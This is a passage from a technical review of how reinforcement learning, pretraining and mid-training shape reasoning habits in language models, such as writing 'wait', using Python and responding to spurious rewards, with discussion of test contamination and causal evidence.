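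Counting per token matters because longer responses contain more of every word. Kou and colleagues note that DeepSeek did not adjust its R1-Zero counts for length. On the problems Liu and colleagues used, R1-Zero's correct responses were eight times as long as the base model's. Length alone could therefore explain the five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words that DeepSeek reported, but not the late spike in "wait", which is too sudden.

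Some of the extra length may be a side effect of the algorithm. The original GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens, so it penalises each token of a wrong 8,000-token response only an eighth as much as each token of a wrong 1,000-token response. Liu and colleagues found that removing this division stopped wrong responses from growing longer and longer.

#### Reinforcement learning without the word

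Kou and colleagues found 18 usable zero-RL runs from base models that lacked the word "wait". The models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The study excluded released models whose published accuracy it could not approximately reproduce. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below the threshold in 17 of the 18 runs.

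The most striking case is Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which reached 91.4% but wrote "wait" only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. In Kou and colleagues' three training runs from Qwen2.5-Math models, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace "wait". When these models began a sentence with a word that might signal a revision, it was nearly always "however".

The gain of 42.9 points is larger than the improvement in the models' reasoning. Kou and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 16.9% before reinforcement learning and 76.0% after it, but Liu and colleagues had measured the same base model at 69.0% when they gave it the questions without a template. Much of the gain may come from learning to handle the prompt. Still, a model can solve most of these problems without writing "wait".

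#### Where the word appears

The released checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B show that "wait" became common during mid-training. At the end of ordinary pretraining, the model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens, and annotators judged 2 of 27 sampled uses reflective. After mid-training, the rate was 4.03 per 1,000 tokens, and annotators judged 15 of 27 uses reflective. The mid-training data included the synthetic reasoning traces that also made "Okay" an effective cue.

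Fine-tuning on traces has a similar effect. Of 14 models fine-tuned on traces from a base model that didn't write "wait", 13 wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens afterwards. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, began many sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, so the habit a model picks up can vary with the traces.

The table shows some of the before-and-after measurements.

| Model after training | Training between the two measurements | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
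|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL from Qwen2.5-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B on traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fine-tuning of Phi-4 on traces | 82.0% → 93.0% | 0 → 1.56 |
| Olmo-3-7B, second stage | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math | Zero-RL from Olmo-3-7B | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
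| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Zero-RL from MiMo-7B | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

The first two rows are the most informative comparison because both models started from Qwen2.5-32B and ended with similar accuracy, but only the one fine-tuned on traces regularly writes "wait". Their starting scores differ because the researchers used different prompts. In the last two rows, training amplified a word that both base models already wrote often.

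This evidence links "wait" to mid-training, but not to particular documents. Mid-training also changed much else about Olmo-3-7B. Beforehand, the model could solve almost none of the problems, so it had little reasoning to interrupt. The traces are the most plausible source of "wait", but Kou and colleagues did not test this by removing the word from the mid-training data and retraining the model.

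The 18 runs also don't include R1-Zero. Its base model wrote "wait" at least occasionally, so R1-Zero may be another case of amplification, but without a base rate we can't say how large the increase was. Olmo-3's traces came from other reasoning models, whose reinforcement learning may have made the word common.

### Three runs from the same base model

General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, is the only run in which reinforcement learning raised a nearly absent word above the threshold for counting it. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in genuine corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." After the same training, the larger Qwen3-14B-Base wrote it 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens, just under the threshold.

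At a rate of one in 434,190 tokens, "wait" would appear in about one of every 27 groups of 16 responses if responses average 1,000 tokens. That is often enough for training to reinforce it occasionally. Kou and colleagues suggest that the habit was latent in the base model, citing the Qwen3 developers' description of a pretraining stage rich in synthetic data and reasoning. The developers don't say whether that data contained reasoning traces.

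Two other groups applied zero-RL to the same base model. In Kou and colleagues' own run, the rate went from 0.02 to 0.03, after briefly reaching 0.08. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the use of "Wait", adjusted for response length, rose from about 0.09 to 0.9 per 1,000 tokens. By Kou and colleagues' threshold, this base model already wrote the word, so the run amplified a rare behaviour.

The base model's measured rate varied from 0.002 to 0.09, depending on the problems, the prompt and the sampling settings. A claim that a base model "lacks" a word therefore applies only to the conditions tested. The run with the highest base rate also had the highest final rate, as we would expect if a higher starting probability makes amplification easier. But three runs with different recipes are too few to establish this, and General-Reasoner started from the lowest rate of the three.

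### When reinforcement learning leaves the word alone or removes it

Frequent use of "wait" by a base model doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will amplify it either. Kou and colleagues applied their own GRPO recipe, without a KL penalty, to the Olmo-3-7B base model. After 400 steps, the model wrote "wait" at 0.81 times the base model's rate. At step 400 of the Allen Institute's own run from the same base model, the rate was 1.58 times its starting value. Adding a small KL penalty to Kou and colleagues' recipe gave an ambiguous result. The recipe therefore affects whether "wait" is amplified, but the experiment doesn't identify which part of the recipe is responsible.

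The size of the increase in the Allen Institute's model also depends on the sampling temperature. The figure of 12.68 is for 1.0. At 0.6, the trained model wrote the word 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.1 for the base model, and 29% of the trained model's responses reached the length limit.

In another experiment, reinforcement learning removed "wait". Kou and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which does not use the word, and fine-tuned it on 512 correct traces containing sentences that began with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word did not appear in about 3 million tokens of the model's output, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

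The limit on response length might have explained the decline in "wait". Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and so earned no reward, which would favour shorter responses with fewer interruptions. The researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted only finished responses, but the word still fell to about one three-thousandth of its earlier rate. When the traces used "Next," instead of "Wait,", a model trained with the longer limit reached similar accuracy, so the improvement did not depend on "wait".

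The simplest explanation is that responses with "wait" earned less reward than responses without it, which would lead policy-gradient training to make the word rarer. A small model might well learn from 512 examples to write the word without learning to do anything useful after it. Kou and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but their result shows that a phrase can disappear during reinforcement learning even if it was common at the start and came from correct solutions.

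### What the word signals

If reinforcement learning makes "wait" more common, the model might start writing it whether or not there is a mistake. Kou and colleagues expected this. To test it, they took the first few correct steps of a solution and made a second copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences.

A "wait" after an error is a hit, and a "wait" after correct steps is a false alarm. Two measures from the study of perception summarise the results:

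d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the word separates errors from correct steps better. A lower c means the model writes the word more readily in both cases.

| | Olmo-3-7B base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an injected error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
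| "Wait" after correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

"Wait" had become more common after correct steps, but its frequency had risen much more after errors. The prediction that it would lose its meaning was therefore wrong, at least for simple arithmetic errors. In the Olmo-3 Think models, where reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on traces, the results changed much less.

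If errors are rare, even the trained model's "wait" would usually not follow one. At these rates, if one passage in 20 contained an error, about 11% of the base model's uses of "wait" would follow an error, compared with about 13% of the trained model's. A person monitoring the model could not treat each "wait" as evidence of a mistake.

The phrasing around the word changed too. The share of uses written as "Wait," fell from 89% to 38%, and sentences that opened with the word shrank from about 12 words to 6. On one problem that both models solved, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times, including "Wait, is that correct?" The trained model wrote it 36 times, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1." The second remark corrects nothing, so some uses had become verbal tics, even though the word was on average a better sign of errors.

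Measuring whether a model revises its work is harder than counting a word. Human annotators labelled 60 sentences from the base model and a late checkpoint, and from these labels the researchers estimated that the share of sentences making a revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. When one language model labelled the same sentences, the estimated share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. A second language model agreed with the humans. The sample is small, and the later share based on human labels could be anywhere from 4% to 36%, but the disagreement is a reason for caution about the many studies of reflection that rely on a single automated judge.

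### Does writing "wait" help?

*Oops, Wait* (2026) found that "wait" was commonly more frequent in incorrect reasoning than in correct reasoning, and interprets this as a sign that models use the word when trying to recover from errors. This kind of comparison doesn't show whether "wait" helps, because if a model writes it mainly when struggling, the word will be associated with wrong answers even if it does help.

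Comparing responses to the same problem holds the problem's difficulty constant. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses from R1-Zero to each of a set of problems and compared those with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the problems, the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate. But the model may reflect because an attempt is already going badly, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of reflection from its cause.

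#### Changes of approach in the middle of a response

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, carried out the largest study of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and collected over a million responses from checkpoints along the way. GPT-4o then marked the responses in which the model abandoned one approach for another after a cue such as "wait".

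Only about 6% of the responses contained such a shift, and shifts did not become more common with training. On MATH-500, the smallest model was right in 14% of the responses with a shift and 33% of those without. The gap shrank to about 8 points once the researchers controlled for the problem, so hard problems, where shifts were more common, explained much of it.

These results count against the idea that sudden insight explains the gains from reinforcement learning in these models. They are weaker evidence about models that write "wait" all the time. The researchers started from model families that rarely use the word and trained for at most 1,000 steps, and Kou and colleagues' results suggest that the word would stay rare under those conditions. The main mathematics run improved accuracy by only four points, and the researchers' measure is narrow because a model can recheck a calculation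 without changing its approach.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro then prompted the models to reconsider. After a first response, they asked for a second with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 51,000 wrong answers became right and 24,000 right answers became wrong, so the gain wasn't just random variation between attempts. On the crosswords, accuracy rose by less than half a point. The cue ended with "Let's think this through step by step", which is close to a phrase already known to improve accuracy on its own, so "wait" can't take all the credit.

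#### Removing and adding expressions of doubt

Studies that prevent a model from writing "wait" have also had conflicting results. Kou and colleagues cite one in which suppressing such words lowered accuracy and another in which it did little harm to RL-trained models' performance. A model can often express the same doubt in other words.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, argue that a model benefits from putting its uncertainty into words, and that "wait" is only the most common way to do so. They blocked two models fine-tuned on R1's traces from using nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". Accuracy fell by around 10%, and the models sometimes switched to other expressions of doubt. Some of the drop may have had other causes, since words like "might" and "check" also have ordinary uses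 in a solution.

In their most direct test, the researchers took wrong responses from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, cut each one off partway through, added an expression of doubt, and let the model continue. Adding "Wait, is that correct?" led to a right answer for about 15% of the failed responses. "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" worked almost as well, although it neither contains "wait" nor asks for a check. When the cut came 90% of the way through, continuing without any added words almost never led to a right answer.

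The wording therefore seems to matter less than the doubt. But every response in this test was wrong, so doubt was always appropriate. In ordinary use a model isn't told when its response is wrong, and inserting "Wait" by fixed rules lowered accuracy in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Kim and colleagues estimate that when reasoning models question a step without having identified an error, the reasoning is wrong only about a quarter of the time. They argue that this questioning is still useful despite the false alarms, because many mistakes never produce a visible contradiction that would prompt a correction.

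They also tried to train models to stop expressing doubt. They asked the models to solve problems without it, kept 800 correct solutions, and fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. One model, which had previously been fine-tuned on R1's traces, fell from 80.0% to 43.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. This is a large effect for 800 correct examples, but the loss of doubt may not fully explain it. The model had solved these problems without expressing doubt, so they were probably easier, and it may have learned to write shorter solutions to every problem.

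Training in the opposite direction gave mixed results. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 800 traces from a public dataset, in which "Wait" appears an average of 77 times per response. For three Qwen base models, accuracy on the same exam rose by up to 2.6 times. Other models of similar size and starting accuracy, which had given words like "Wait" very low probability before fine-tuning, got much worse. They conclude that a model can quickly pick up the habit of expressing doubt if its earlier training has prepared it. But the traces also demonstrate long, careful solutions, so the improvement can't be attributed to doubt alone.

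Kim and colleagues support their view with a proof. Let H be the model's initial uncertainty about the answer, ρ the lowest probability that it expresses doubt at any step, and δ the least amount by which each such expression reduces its uncertainty. The average number of steps needed to bring the uncertainty down to a level η is then at most

(H − η) / (ρδ).

If the uncertainty starts at 4 bits and the model expresses doubt at 10% of steps, removing at least half a bit each time, it needs at most 60 steps to reach a target of 1 bit. But the proof assumes that expressing doubt reliably helps, which critics of the "aha moment" dispute. A model can also become more certain of a wrong answer.

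### Where the checking comes from

OLMo-2 provides the clearest evidence that the word "wait" and the checking that follows it have separate origins. Essential AI found that these models responded to "Wait," by correcting mistakes, and got better at this as pretraining went on. But Kou and colleagues found that the 7B base model wrote the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and the assistants trained from it never wrote it. Pretraining had taught the model how to continue after "wait" without making it likely to write the word.

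A model can also develop complex self-correction during training without phrases like "Wait, wait", as happened in an attempt to reproduce R1-Zero described in *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025). The model's internal activity before the word may also matter more than the word. Ward and colleagues had already found activity in a base model that tends to precede backtracking. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) takes a similar approach with a Llama model fine-tuned on R1's traces, scoring 32,768 internal features by how much each contributes to the model's tendency to write "wait".

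A model that can correct a mistake when prompted may still rarely do so unprompted. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models without reasoning training recovered from a wrong path and reached the right answer in fewer than 1% of responses. Reasoning models did so far more often, and in 22% to 35% of those recoveries they had questioned a step before any error was apparent. But all of those reasoning models had learned from reasoning traces, so the comparison can't show what reinforcement learning would have added without those traces.

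The best current explanation is that models get some ability to correct mistakes from pretraining, and get both "wait" and much of the habit of using it from reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen that habit, leave it unchanged or remove it. The main uncertainty is how models like Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B became accurate without the word. Kou and colleagues counted words rather than checks in those models' outputs, so the models may have learned to check silently, to check using different words, or to make fewer mistakes.

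## Does changing the earlier training data change what reinforcement learning amplifies?

Released models that differ in one habit usually also differ in training data, prompts and skill at mathematics. Any of these could explain why reinforcement learning affects them differently. A stronger test is to change the earlier training and then apply the same reinforcement learning to each version.

### Models with three ways to write a solution

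Zhao and colleagues pretrained models from scratch, most of them on mathematical web pages and code plus some mixture of three synthetic collections of problems and solutions. In TinyGSM, every solution is a Python function called "simple_math_problem". OpenMathInstruct1 also uses Python, but puts the code between special tags. OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary sentences. The researchers could therefore tell which collection a response resembled by searching for the function name or the tags, and they counted everything else as ordinary text.

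They then trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a reward for correct answers. Their main algorithm was PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm related to GRPO. A model with 150 million weights, pretrained on all three collections, at first used a mixture of formats. Within its first pass through the training problems, it switched almost entirely to writing TinyGSM functions, and its accuracy rose fastest over the same period.

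With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model still wrote some solutions in ordinary sentences. Pass@1 was about the same, and pass@64 no longer fell. Removing the penalty gave similar results to the default setting, so the default did little to preserve variety.

#### Which format wins

In most runs, the format that was most accurate at the start became dominant, even if it was not the most common. One model was pretrained on one pass of TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1. At first, 62% of its responses were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% were in the TinyGSM format, but it soon switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format.

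When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 to eight passes, the model converged on that dataset's format instead, and its accuracy on the test problems fell. This happened even though the model started with a similar mixture of formats and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate. GRPO converged on the same format as PPO in each case. The pretraining data therefore affected what reinforcement learning amplified, in a way that was not visible in how often the model initially used each format.

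This result is puzzling, because training should favour the format that earns more reward. One possible reason is that OpenMathInstruct1 draws on the GSM8K training problems, which the researchers also used for reinforcement learning. After eight passes, the model may have memorised some solutions in that format. Those solutions would have earned rewards during training without helping on new problems.

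Models of different sizes can also converge on different formats after pretraining on the same text. A model with a billion weights, pretrained on all three collections, converged on ordinary sentences, even though that had been its rarest format and had been less accurate than TinyGSM. If the accuracy of each format had stayed fixed, reinforcement learning should not have favoured ordinary sentences. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in natural language, so its accuracy in that format may have improved faster.

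Reinforcement learning also amplified much smaller details. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM increasingly copied the question into the comment at the top of its function, as TinyGSM does, and settled on one style of quotation mark. But the gains went beyond style. Training on GSM8K raised one of the larger models' scores on the harder MATH-500 problems from 33.4% to 43.6%. GPT-4.5 classified most of the errors that training corrected as misreadings of the question or faulty logic.

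### Four behaviours that helped Qwen

Formats are easy to count, but most of the interest in reasoning models is in how they solve problems. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

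They applied the same 250 steps of PPO to two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both scored poorly at first, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. To find out why, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in the models' responses:

- Verification is checking a result, for example by comparing a total with the target.
- Backtracking is giving up on an approach that isn't working and trying another.
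- Subgoal setting is breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining is working back from the target, for example by noticing that 32 is 8 × 4 and then trying to make 8.

Qwen's base model showed all four behaviours more often than Llama's. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed them more often than the small Llama did, but still rarely backtracked. This comparison alone cannot show that the behaviours caused Qwen's improvement, because the two families differ in many other ways.

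#### Priming Llama

The researchers therefore gave Llama the behaviours before reinforcement learning by briefly fine-tuning it on examples, which they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples, which were Countdown solutions showing chosen combinations of the behaviours. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama improved during reinforcement learning at least as much as Qwen.

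Two control sets tested whether Llama had just learned to write more. One contained empty reasoning, and the other contained meaningless placeholder text as long as the real examples. Llama reached only 30% to 35% after priming with either set, about the same as without priming.

In another test, the priming examples showed the right behaviours but all ended in wrong answers. Llama did just as well as it had after priming with correct solutions. This makes sense if Llama needed to learn a way to search, which reinforcement learning could then improve. But a wrong Countdown solution can still contain correct sums and sensible decisions to abandon dead ends, so the experiment doesn't show that the quality of the reasoning is irrelevant.

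Reinforcement learning amplified only some of the behaviours that priming had added. When the priming examples contained all four behaviours, verification and backtracking became more common while subgoal setting and backward chaining became rarer. Either of the two declining behaviours persisted when the examples combined it only with backtracking, so whether a behaviour persisted depended partly on which others the examples contained.

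The wording that signals a behaviour can also fade while the behaviour continues. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. Something similar could explain how other models become accurate without ever writing "wait".

#### Putting the behaviours into ordinary mathematics

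Priming on Countdown might only teach a model to play Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also looked for the behaviours in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were rare there. They used Qwen2.5-32B to select pages with the behaviours and pages with almost none, and to rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens, a tiny amount for pretraining.

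Llama matched Qwen's improvement on Countdown after further pretraining on the pages with the behaviours, but improved little after training on the other set. The same model had rewritten both sets in the same format, so neither the format nor the influence of Qwen's writing can easily explain the difference. Selecting pages for the behaviours may still have favoured better mathematics, because people who check their work on a web page may also explain it more carefully.

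Gandhi and colleagues describe the behaviours as necessary for this kind of improvement, which goes further than their evidence. They showed that adding the behaviours helped Llama. Showing that Qwen needed them would require removing them while leaving its other abilities intact. The closest test primed Qwen with empty reasoning, which stopped it from exploring the behaviours but also trained it to skip its reasoning altogether.

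### Changing Llama on a larger scale

*OctoThinker* tested whether mid-training could make Llama respond to reinforcement learning as well as Qwen does. In a first comparison, GRPO on mathematics problems made Qwen2.5-3B's responses steadily longer and more accurate, but Llama-3.2-3B began its responses with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

The researchers next mid-trained Llama for 20 billion tokens on different collections of mathematical web pages, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Pages from MegaMath-Web-Pro led to large gains, while pages from FineMath-4plus led to only marginal gains and did not fix the repetition problem. Replacing a tenth of the web pages with long reasoning traces improved the results further but made training unstable, with responses suddenly growing much longer and accuracy dropping. Changing the prompt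 and gradually raising the length limit reduced this instability.

The final recipe first used 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages. It then used 20 billion tokens from one of three mixtures, which contained long reasoning traces, short solutions or both. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on long traces performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

Mid-training had also raised Llama's score on MATH-500 from 7.4% to 25.8% before any reinforcement learning. The comparison with the original Llama therefore can't separate a better starting score from a better response to reinforcement learning.

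In a longer mid-training run, checkpoints after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the later one did better afterwards. The model trained on short solutions scored higher on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning than the one trained on long traces (31.4% against 25.8%), but slightly lower afterwards. Earlier data can affect how much a model gains from reinforcement learning, even when its initial score doesn't predict the difference.

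### Rewards that ignore the right answer

If a base model already has useful habits, even a poor reward might make them more common. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using less and less informative rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and the table shows its gains after 300 steps.

| Reward | Responses that earn it | Gain in percentage points |
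|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Those that match a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any response, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

On the 2024 AIME, rewarding incorrect answers, rewarding at random and rewarding format each added about 10 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers can work because many are close to the right ones, which means much of the reasoning behind them is sound.

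By contrast, Llama and OLMo-2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse when rewarded at random or for incorrect answers, though OLMo-2 improved when rewarded for correct ones. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one.

#### Python without a computer

The Qwen2.5-Math models have an unusual habit of solving problems in Python, although they could not run the code. When asked for the distance between two points, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short program, predicted its output to 15 decimal places, and then gave the correct answer of 3√13.

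Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.) Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with Python to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 59.5%, about half of the gain from random rewards.

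Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly. When they made Qwen2.5-Math-7B start its responses with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for including the word "python" put code in over 99% of its responses within 20 steps, and improved accuracy at least as much as the forced opening.

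When responses containing Python earned nothing, the format reward no longer helped, but the reward for incorrect answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500. Python therefore explains only part of the improvement. Some of the rest may come from other changes, such as less repetition.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, used Python in 92% of its responses but was right only 39.9% of the time with code, compared with 61.5% without it. The successful training runs reduced its use of code, and 94% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from code to sentences. Reinforcement learning can therefore make the same habit more common in one model and less common in another, depending on how well each model uses it.

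#### How random rewards can favour a common habit

GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so the updates from random rewards should cancel out over many groups. Shao and colleagues argue that they don't cancel because of clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of responses can change the model.

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch. With the commonly used clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a reward no longer pushes the token's probability up once r is above 1.2, but a penalty still pushes it down. Below 0.8, only a reward still has an effect. When rewards are random, clipping therefore tends to pull the probability back towards its old value.

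This pull works in only one direction on very likely tokens. A token that starts with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit of 1.2 times its old probability, since that would be 1.08. It can fall below the lower limit of 0.72 and get pulled back up, but it is never pulled down. A token that starts at 0.02 can cross either limit. So on average, clipping favours tokens that were already very likely, and in Qwen2.5-Math these often begin or continue a Python program.

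To test this explanation, the researchers removed clipping in three ways. None of the runs showed the steady rise in Python or a reliable improvement in accuracy. However, results varied widely across repeated runs without clipping, and some runs improved a lot by chance.

The original paper left the exact mechanism open, but Shao and colleagues' revised abstract of February 2026 presents clipping as the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, includes the objection that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal, and concludes that the question is still open.

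### Had Qwen already seen the test?

The most serious objection is that MATH-500 may have been in Qwen's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems, many of which nobody could solve without the missing part.

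On LiveMathBench, a test from May 2025 that is newer than the model, it never reproduced the rest of a problem and answered only 2% correctly. The random-reward experiment shows a similar pattern. On the 2025 AIME, held after the models' training data ended, spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues then generated new problems by writing long arithmetic expressions with random numbers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, rewarding correct answers steadily improved its accuracy. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that spurious rewards had helped on MATH-500 by making the model recall memorised answers.

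This test removes contamination, but it also changes the task. Calculating a long expression leaves little choice of method, so there may have been no useful habit for random rewards to amplify. A better test would use new problems that resemble those in MATH-500. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling the original answers. But it stopped using Python when they retold the problems as different stories. It may therefore have memorised types of problem and how to solve them, as well as particular answers.

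#### A low starting score

Another objection is that the starting score of 49.4% understates what the base model can do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make this criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, and argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a standard prompt that includes examples. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format greatly reduced the base model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to this format.

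The prompt can make as much difference as the random rewards. The 69.0% that Liu and colleagues measured without a template is close to the 70.8% the model reached after training with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers as the original experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's accuracy by 19.4 points without any training.

These objections largely undermine the random-reward result as evidence of better reasoning. They weaken the claim that reinforcement learning amplifies what the model already learned less, because remembered answers and the ability to respond well without a template also come from earlier training. The increase in Python is also a direct measurement of behaviour, so it doesn't depend on whether the test scores are trustworthy.

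### Random rewards in 2026

Later experiments reproduced the difference between model families. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), training with incorrect rewards improved Qwen3-8B across six benchmarks, while the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B stayed low. The paper treats Qwen3-8B's gains as a sign of contamination. That inference is weak, because a model with useful habits that are easy to amplify would produce the same pattern. When tested with unfinished problems, Qwen3-8B also showed less evidence of memorised answers than Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

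*Probe with Participation Trophies* avoids leaked tests by using newly generated arithmetic word problems. It compares checkpoints of one model, OLMo-2-7B. For checkpoints from early pretraining, even rewarding correct answers did little. For later pretraining checkpoints, rewarding correct answers helped, but random rewards remained weak. Once mid-training had begun, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains.

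The best-controlled experiment trained two checkpoints on identical responses with random rewards, one from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. When the earlier checkpoint generated the responses, the average gain over 16 runs was 0.6 points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. When the later checkpoint generated them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 respectively. One run took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, far above its average gain. The large variation between runs may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit from random rewards in OLMo-2.

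The researchers then replaced the questions with random tokens, which left nothing to solve or remember. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems in the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction also specified how to write the final answer, so some of this gain may come from the model writing answers in a form the grading program can read. Either way, leaked test questions can't explain all improvements from random rewards.

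### Which results show cause?

Comparing Qwen, Llama and OLMo gives only correlational evidence about the effect of pretraining data. Their developers used different data, and nobody outside Alibaba and Meta knows everything Qwen and Llama were trained on. Qwen writes Python and also benefits from random rewards, but this doesn't show that Python in its pretraining data caused the benefit. The forced-opening experiment shows that using Python helps Qwen, but no one has pretrained the model again without the code.

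Changing the earlier training data and then applying the same reinforcement learning gives much better evidence of cause. When Zhao and colleagues changed the amount of one collection, a different format became dominant after reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues' two sets of web pages come closest to isolating the effect of particular ways of reasoning. *OctoThinker* shows that mid-training can change the outcome on a larger scale, but its mixtures differ in too many ways to tell which feature of the text mattered. The comparison of the two OLMo-2 checkpoints has the same limitation, since even 5 billion tokens of mid-training can change many things at once.

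None of these experiments changed only one word or habit while leaving the rest of the text alone. The edit that turned "chicken" into a cue was that precise. Training the edited and unedited models with the same rewards would show whether "Chicken" becomes more common in the edited model and "Okay" in the unedited one.

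## Can reinforcement learning produce abilities the base model lacks?

In the experiments, editing earlier training data changed which habits reinforcement learning made common, but the models mostly had those habits before reinforcement learning began. According to the ceiling claim, reinforcement learning can only amplify what the model already has. The dispute is about whether anyone has found a counterexample and what would count as one.

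### The case for a ceiling

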